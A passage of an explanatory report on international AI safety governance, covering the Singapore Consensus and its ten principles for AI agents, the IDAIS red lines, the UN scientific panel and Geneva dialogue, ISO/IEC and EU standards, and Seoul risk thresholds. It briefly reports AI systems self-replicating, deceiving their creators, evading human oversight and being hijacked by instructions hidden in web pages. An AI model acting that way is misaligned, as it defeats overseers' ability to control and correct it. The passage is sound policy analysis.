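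The Singapore Consensus acknowledges limits to what research can achieve. It says that researchers had for years foreseen some prominent incidents of the past year and known how to mitigate them. On AI-generated images of child abuse, it calls the science comparatively mature and says that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. More research would not have prevented those harms, and the exchange had excluded the policy questions that prevention depended on.

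### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 exchange also produced a companion report on AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, for example by running programs or making purchases. The report collects practices that several developers or governments had adopted independently and organises them under ten principles.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent can do only what its current task needs |
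| Traceable identity | Others can verify which agent acted, and for whom |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did |
| Validated deployment | Release depends on tests suited to the agent's autonomy and setting |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page |
| Multi-agent stability | Groups of agents do not fail through their interactions |
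| Runtime assurance | The agent keeps behaving as it did when its developer approved it |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop and reverse its actions, and it cannot prevent them |
| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted |
| Human oversight | People make the decision at set points, depending on the risk |

Least privilege is fairly close to a testable rule. Suppose a company tells an agent to fix a bug in one folder of code. A tester can instruct the agent to change a file elsewhere or contact a website, and see whether the system blocks it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex already has limits that can be tested this way, since by default it has no network access and can edit only the folder it is working in.

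They can't so easily tell whether the limits are right, because the principle requires the minimum that the task needs and nobody has defined that minimum. Two testers would probably agree on it for the bug, but for organising a business trip, one might let the agent read all the traveller's email and another only the messages from the airline.

Multi-agent stability is much further from having a rule. Agents that are safe alone can fail as a group, for instance when one makes a mistake and the others act on it. The companion report advises companies to test for such behaviour even if each agent has passed its own tests. It does not specify how many agents to include, how long to run them or what result would count as failure, so two companies could follow the advice with entirely different tests. An inspector could check whether a company caps the number of agents working at once, as Anthropic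 does in one product, but nobody knows which cap would keep a group stable. Agents from rival companies will also interact in practice, but their makers may be unwilling to lend them to each other for tests.

The evidence of convergence is also less independent than it looks. For six of the ten principles, the document cites guidance on agents from IMDA, which organised the exchange and supplied two of the writing coordinators. MLex (2026) reports that Singapore published a new version of that guidance in the same week, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The document also cites American, Chinese and European sources, so the agreement is real, but Singapore had a large part in deciding what was agreed.

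### Why rivals might share safety research

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus argue that safety research is often an area of mutual interest, meaning that competitors gain by sharing it. They give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. No company or country benefits from an AI disaster, wherever it starts, and one bad accident could turn the public against every company's products.

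Sharing a safety method with a rival can benefit a developer even if the rival offers nothing in return. Suppose an accident at the rival's laboratory would do the developer 100 units of harm, and the method would cut the yearly chance of one from 5 to 3 per cent. Sharing it would then spare the developer an average of 2 units of harm a year. In the release game, by contrast, each side needed some assurance about the other. But if the method also helped the rival build a stronger model, and this did the developer 3 units of harm a year, the developer would do better to keep it secret. The benefit also shrinks if the rival might not use the method, and the contributors say that developers often leave known safeguards unused.

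So the argument is weakest for methods that also reveal or increase what a model can do. A tool that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. A hard test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon contains sensitive knowledge, and a rival could learn from the score how capable the model is. Britain kept China out of the testing session at Bletchley partly for such reasons. Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and that exception may cover much of the most important research. They also warn that methods for supervising very capable systems could help developers build systems that people cannot monitor.

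According to the Singapore Consensus, the better candidates for cooperation reveal little. One is an agreed definition of a risk threshold. Another is a computer-chip mechanism that would let a country prove it is keeping an agreement without exposing its models, though engineers still have to make it efficient and build it into data centres.

The Singapore Consensus also proposes shared reporting of incidents, as aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. This is harder than it looks, because a company that reports its own failure is embarrassed, while its competitors get most of the benefit. All companies gain if they all report, but each is tempted to stay quiet, as in the release game. Aviation regulators can demand reports. For AI, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international reporting pilot as a first step at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October 2026, according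 to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A pilot would at least show whether companies report incidents when they don't have to.

### Whether money and joint projects followed

In May 2026 Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for projects prioritised through the consensus, but did not name the funders, amounts or projects. Other money has gone to similar research without any stated connection to Singapore. Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) describes a joint call for proposals from Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and three other funders. The call opened on 11 June 2026, and its subject matches one of the ten principles. The funders had probably planned it before the exchange, since five organisations are unlikely to have agreed on a funding programme in the three weeks that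 followed.

The British-led Alignment Project is an example of a more definite commitment. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI put in $7.5 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also supported it. Competing companies can evidently pay for safety research together. None of the backers Cummings names is Chinese, however, so the project offers little evidence about cooperation between the United States and China, where the mutual-interest argument would matter most.

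Singapore's safety institute also lists two joint technical projects on its page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*: a study with its Korean counterpart on whether agents leak data during routine office tasks, and a challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Both fit the agenda, but the institute does not present either as a result of the consensus, and safety institutes were already testing models together before the first exchange.

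The clearest follow-up has come from Singapore's government. On the opening day in 2026 it announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, which AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) calls the first of its kind in Asia. Officials must have prepared this beforehand. In September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went well beyond research and proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could still set safeguards and standards.

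### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists had already reached a bolder agreement through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023. Bengio, Yao, Russell and several others who later worked on the Singapore reports took part. These dialogues are what diplomats call track II talks, in which nobody officially represents a government. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, describes such meetings as bringing together mainly technical people from American, Chinese and other institutions to discuss catastrophic risks.

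| Dialogue | Date | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | The world needs coordinated action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Developers should not cross certain red lines |
| Venice | Later in 2024 | Developers must show their governments that they will not cross them |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Countries should cooperate against the risk of misaligned AI |

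The Beijing meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the summary in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the statement would prohibit, among other things, systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Singapore contributors agreed on what to study, whereas the Beijing statement is an agreement on action, because developers who accepted it would have to give up such systems.

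IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its Venice meeting, proposes an international body that could in time set standards for checking compliance. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. For a large developer, losing a major market would be a far heavier penalty than a $1 million fine under California's law, and could change the best choice in the release game.

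There is still no way to measure whether a model has crossed a red line. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which language models reportedly replicated themselves. It is unclear whether those models crossed the Beijing red line, which may depend on whether the researchers had told them to replicate and how much help they had. More than two years after Beijing, the Singapore contributors still list "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the problems that need research.

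Officials liked the scientists' proposal more than they acted on it. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day in Beijing. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". One of the company heads was Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, which later signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for a safety framework. The European Code of Practice addresses some of the scientists' concerns, but Bengio helped draft it, so the influence of the dialogues is as hard to trace as that of the International AI Safety Report.

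No government or company seems to have adopted the red lines as they stand, and the enforcement body does not exist. In October 2026, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

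## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2026

The Singapore Consensus reflects only the views of the researchers who contributed to it, and most governments had no part in choosing them. The United Nations now has two bodies on AI in which every government has some say. Member states agreed to create them in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology, but took another eleven months to settle how the bodies would work. The terms are in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

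| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Review existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation for up to two days a year |
| Text | An annual report that does not prescribe policy, plus shorter briefs | A summary by the two co-chairs |
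| Excluded | Military AI | Military AI |
| Mandate so far | Members serve until February 2029 | Geneva in July 2026, New York in May 2027 |

Governments decided to hold the Dialogue annually but scheduled only two sessions. They will review the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. If they end the Dialogue, the panel will lose the meeting where it is supposed to present its annual report, though its co-chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

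### How governments chose the experts

During the negotiations, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. They couldn't agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own procedures. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments decide how the climate panel works.

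Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call and drew up a single list of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. He chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each. Eight members are from Africa, including Vukosi Marivate, who spoke at the National Academies workshop in 2023. By Oweke's count, four members work mainly for large American technology companies. The members elected Yoshua Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

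### The vote on the panel

In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

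The United States had little support, even from its allies. Newsday reports that allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel in principle but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

American opposition had less effect on the panel than it probably had on the New Delhi Declaration, because the Assembly could appoint the panel by majority vote. But the Assembly could not make the United States cooperate afterwards. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand information from developers, and most leading developers are American. The panel also relies on voluntary contributions, the first of which came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy.

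### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its members first met in March and had about three months to write the report, during which they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, which the panel often cites.

| Domain | A main finding |
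|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Capabilities are improving faster than methods of testing them |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task brings measurable gains where people and infrastructure are ready for it |
| The economy | Gains require investment in skills and data, and it is unclear who will get them |
| Security, systems and the environment | AI agents give attackers new tools and new targets |
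| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasive AI can be just as effective when its claims are false |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People use chatbots for companionship and therapy well ahead of the safety evidence |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure their real effects |

The panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. It argues that countries need the capacity to influence, test and adapt AI, as well as access to it. One of its examples is Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis", and patients have been told that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics.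 Such errors could leave a clinic worse off than if it had no access to the system.

On safety, the panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Companies largely design the tests of their own models, and tests soon go out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Four months after the panel's report, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 74.2 per cent for a model that could use tools.

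The panel acknowledges gaps in the evidence. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish studies found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about biological misuse. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". Two months earlier the Singapore contributors, including Bengio, had warned of a possible major attack within months or years. The two statements are compatible, but a minister who read only one could get a very different sense of the urgency.

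### A report without recommendations

Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's report makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs deliberately left recommendations out. They had little choice, because the resolution calls for a "non-prescriptive" report. Guterres, who was not bound by that requirement, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

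Some passages still come close to advice. The panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health care. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. That may be right, but the panel is poorly placed to judge whether the UN should host them, because the UN created it.

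### Whether the panel is independent

Guterres called the panel "fully independent" at the launch (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel's report does not establish this. They object that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, publishes no declarations of members' interests, and doesn't explain how it chose its topics or settled disagreements. They do not oppose having a panel; Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

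Parts of the criticism go too far. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. But the panel writes that it had "full discretion" over the content, and its members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. The critics also think that catastrophic risk gets too much attention compared with the harms of existing systems. Yet the panel's report has sections on underserved languages, disinformation, children's rights, and jobs and the economy.

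They have a stronger case about members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their service, but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. A promise not to take instructions is no substitute for publication, because an employee of a technology company may have an interest in what the panel writes about the industry even if the employer never gives an instruction.

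Their complaint that the report hides disagreement is also convincing. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which points anyone rejected. For example, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing the risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but doesn't say whether all 40 members believe this or only most. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish it. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for such a procedure in July.

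The critics add that the panel faults developers for testing their own models but then relies on evidence from developers. This criticism is fair for the passage on cyberattacks, which draws heavily on Anthropic's account of its model Mythos. It is less fair for the estimate of how quickly AI agents are improving at long software tasks, which comes from METR, an outside evaluator.

The UN seems to have conceded part of the argument since then. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Byline Times, a British newspaper, had alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it was assessing. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone altered a finding, but until members' declarations are public, outsiders cannot check whether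 those with a conflict did not work on the relevant passages.

### The Geneva session

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the official figures as delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. Nearly three times as many countries attended as signed the Paris statement. Tanner and colleagues describe the Dialogue as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, though actual attendance was a little lower.

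The United States took part despite having voted against the panel. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres set out four priorities, which the IISD, a sustainable development institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, although governments had excluded military AI from the Dialogue's mandate.

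The co-chairs wrote a summary of the meeting, and governments did not negotiate a declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit, so sustained investment is essential. The third is that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

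None of the four areas of agreement listed by the co-chairs mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse, although the panel had just presented its findings on both. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants acknowledged that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than methods of managing the risks. But they didn't agree on enough for the co-chairs to list the danger as a separate area.

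### Capacity first or safety first

The consultation before the session helps explain this. Over six months, the organisers asked about priorities and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop, use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* lists civil society, academia and the private sector among them.

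The governments' ranking fits the argument that defenders of the New Delhi agenda had made for putting access first, but it doesn't mean that governments oppose safety. The submissions are also not representative, because people chose whether to send one.

Still, the ranking is a good guide to what 193 governments can agree on. A text that all of them must accept tends to cover what most want and the powerful ones don't mind. Capacity-building fits that description, since China had asked the panel to treat it as a "core issue" and the American message about adoption was at least compatible with it. Safety rules, by contrast, would mainly constrain a few countries, including the two most powerful.

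Universal membership changes what an agreement covers more than it strengthens the commitment. The co-chairs' summary calls investment essential, but its passage on convergence doesn't name an amount or a payer. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) had asked for financing and measurable progress on behalf of developing countries. Developing countries were in the majority in Geneva, and capacity was their first priority, yet they received much the same kind of promise as in New Delhi.

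The meeting gave many governments a chance to be heard that they had not had before. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. At a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, more than one expert saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Experts at that discussion also thought the panel's report had helped move the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. If they are right, the panel may have done more for safety at the UN than the Dialogue did.

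### The Chinese and American groupings

China and the United States each gathered a smaller group of countries that summer. On 25 and 26 June, less than two weeks before Geneva, the US State Department held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, the supply-chain alliance that India had joined in February. The United States and 34 other nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, endorsing a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation.

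| | UN track | WAICO | AI Opportunity statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | General Assembly | China | United States |
| Countries | Open to 193; 163 came to Geneva | 29 signatories | 35, including the United States |
| Main emphasis | Scientific evidence and discussion | Cooperation and help with domestic AI | Growth and adoption |
| What it can offer | An independent assessment and a seat for everyone | Chinese technology and experience | American technology, with some money through Pax Silica |

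Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has done much yet. Experts at the discussion in July noted that WAICO had no Western signatories and few African ones, and described it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. The State Department had announced three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a trial in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

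Some evidence suggests that the three can divide the work. Only the UN has a scientific panel. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that officials want the Dialogue to complement other initiatives, not centralise them. China voted for the UN panel, and Guterres spoke at the opening in Shanghai (McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). Countries also join more than one group. El Salvador, Costa Rica and Germany all joined Pax Silica at a summit in June. El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva meeting in July, Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations on the UN resolution, and Germany is one of the panel's donors.

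They compete mainly over capacity, which governments had ranked first. The UN can describe what poorer countries lack, but it has no chips or models to give them. The United States and China have both, and can attach conditions. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Many Pax Silica members have since asked for assurances that they will keep access to American models. A government worried about losing that access may hesitate to support a UN rule that the United States opposes.

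So the UN has direct competitors in its political work but not in its scientific work. One expert thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies rather than create new frameworks. That will be difficult if the United States and China, the two largest players, follow different plans. Several other experts worried that the rival groupings would divide the discussion into an American and a Chinese side.

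### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

The UN's existing bodies can't supply that oversight. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* says the panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and the Dialogue has no such powers either. In the one relevant negotiation ahead, the co-chairs of the New York session in May 2027 must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres's deadline falls during the Assembly session that will carry out the review, so governments could in principle adopt a framework then. But a list of priorities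 would fall far short of a framework with oversight. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading, starting with the US government, which voted against the panel.

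## From summit promises to technical standards

The independent oversight that Guterres wants would need technical standards, because inspectors can't check a rule that each country interprets in its own way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are two of the main bodies that write international standards. Their members are national standards bodies, and they run a joint committee on AI. They usually take years to finish a text, whereas a summit publishes one within a few days of opening.

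### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The procedure in the ISO/IEC directives (2026) has six stages. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have chosen to take an active part in a committee.

| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks, on whether to start | Two-thirds of those voting, with at least four or five of them supplying experts |
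| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on each draft for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same |
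| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish within six weeks | Nothing more |

According to ISO, the experts who write the draft act independently rather than as delegates of their countries. National bodies bring in national interests at the later stages, when they comment and vote.

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they can still go ahead if they fail. Objectors may appeal but have no veto, whereas a government can veto a sentence in a summary by the UN's climate panel.

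The vote count alone decides the two final ballots. Suppose that 30 participating members vote on a draft, 21 for and 9 against. The draft has 70 per cent support, which is more than two-thirds, but it fails because 30 per cent of the votes are against it. If ten other national bodies also vote, all in favour, the share against falls to 9 in 40, or 22.5 per cent, and the draft passes. With only the original 30 votes, it would also pass if three of the nine objectors had given no technical reasons, because their votes would not count and only 6 of the remaining 27 would be against.

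The normal voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, even if every draft passes the first time. Writing the drafts and answering the comments takes much longer. If a project has not reached the final vote after 36 months, ISO and IEC cancel it automatically, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

Officials had finished the Paris and New Delhi declarations before the leaders arrived, so it is a little unfair to compare the standards process with a two-day summit. The two processes differ more in how they treat objections. A government that dislikes a declaration can stay out without giving detailed reasons, as the United States did in Paris, and the next host may then drop whatever that government disliked. A standards committee has to answer every comment, but it doesn't count a no vote that lacks technical reasons, and it can publish over the objector's opposition.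 This makes it harder for one powerful country to weaken a text by threatening to stay away. But nobody has to use the finished standard unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

### The pace of AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its work on AI. According to the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the pre-draft stage dates from August 2020, the draft from November 2022 and the published standard from 18 December 2023, nearly 40 months in all. The standard came out less than seven weeks after the Bletchley summit, but the work was almost finished by then, so it was not a result of the summit.

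An organisation of any size can use ISO/IEC 42001, whether it builds AI or only buys it. This breadth limits what the standard can show about a particular model. Two developers could both have good management systems yet test for the same danger in quite different ways.

In Europe the delay has changed the law. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to comply with the matching duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked two regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

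In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures to speed up work on the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The first standard followed in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was 41 months after the request, and the other standards were still under development.

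CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces a new standard for quality management, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard gives providers a clearer way to comply with one article of the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it mostly concerns how an organisation works. Such standards are probably easier to finish, because the drafters don't have to agree on how to measure a model.

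The EU postponed the duties that depended on the missing standards. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. A recital in the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

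By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, the kind the summits have mostly discussed. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead. The European Parliament's researchers note that only a harmonised standard gives a company the presumption of conformity.

Developing standards faster might make the process less open. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how these organisations develop AI standards. Outsiders can find it as hard to see who argued for what in a standards committee as at a summit, even though committees may look more neutral.

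### The thresholds that governments planned at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced their safety commitments, 27 countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, working with companies, researchers and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

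The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this more boldly, presenting the countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had announced a plan to collaborate and an ambition to have proposals ready, but they had not promised that the thresholds would be the same in every country.

Even so, the ministers went further than the governments at Bletchley by naming two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. The first illustrates how much a usable threshold has to specify. The right-hand column is an invented example.

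| Element | What the Seoul statement offers | What a usable threshold might specify |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Meaningfully assist" with chemical or biological weapons | Help for novices with a harmless laboratory task that uses the same skills |
| Test | None | A trial in which half the novices, chosen at random, may use the model |
| Conditions | Without appropriate safeguards | Safeguards off, five days, the same equipment and internet access for everyone |
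| Pass mark | "Severe" | The model raises the success rate by less than 10 percentage points |
| Assessor | Governments promote "credible external evaluations" | A named institute that the developer does not pay |
| Consequence | Governments work with developers on safeguards | No release until new safeguards pass a second test |

The idea for the test comes from the researcher Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise. Righetti thinks a model that does poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions perfectly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti therefore suggests starting with the evidence that would convince policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and designing practical tests based on that.

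People could still disagree about what a trial like this showed. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it, in a trial with 50 people in each group. The measured increase is 10 points, but the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 24. With 200 people in each group, the margin would still be about 7 points.

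The threshold therefore also needs a rule for inconclusive results, and governments have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe. Under that rule, the developer couldn't release the model, because the trial can't exclude an increase of more than 10 points. If the government had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer could release it after the same trial.

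A threshold based on training compute avoids most of these problems, because compute is much easier to measure than danger. But it can only be used to select models for closer inspection, and it needs frequent revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. A procedure that gives drafters 36 months is far too slow for that. A standard could define how to count compute and let a body that can act quickly set the threshold.

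The statement leaders endorsed in Paris in February 2025 contains no risk threshold. The companies' safety frameworks and the European Code of Practice don't set a common threshold for companies either, and the Paris Call contains only a promise of a common framework for evaluation.

### Why the methods are still missing

The lack of a shared threshold is partly political, but risk experts also disagree about how to calculate the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on how best to model AI risk. According to the paper, the Seoul commitments, the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 all recommend assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods without explaining what those are.

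Other industries have had such methods for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, used fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a reactor overheats only when two pumps both fail, and each pump independently fails 1 time in 100, the chance of overheating is 1 in 10,000.

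Jackson and colleagues explain why this works less well for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump can fail, but nobody can do that for a model that people use for almost anything. AI systems can also fail in ways that hide the error. Cybersecurity methods have a different weakness, because they assume human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly.

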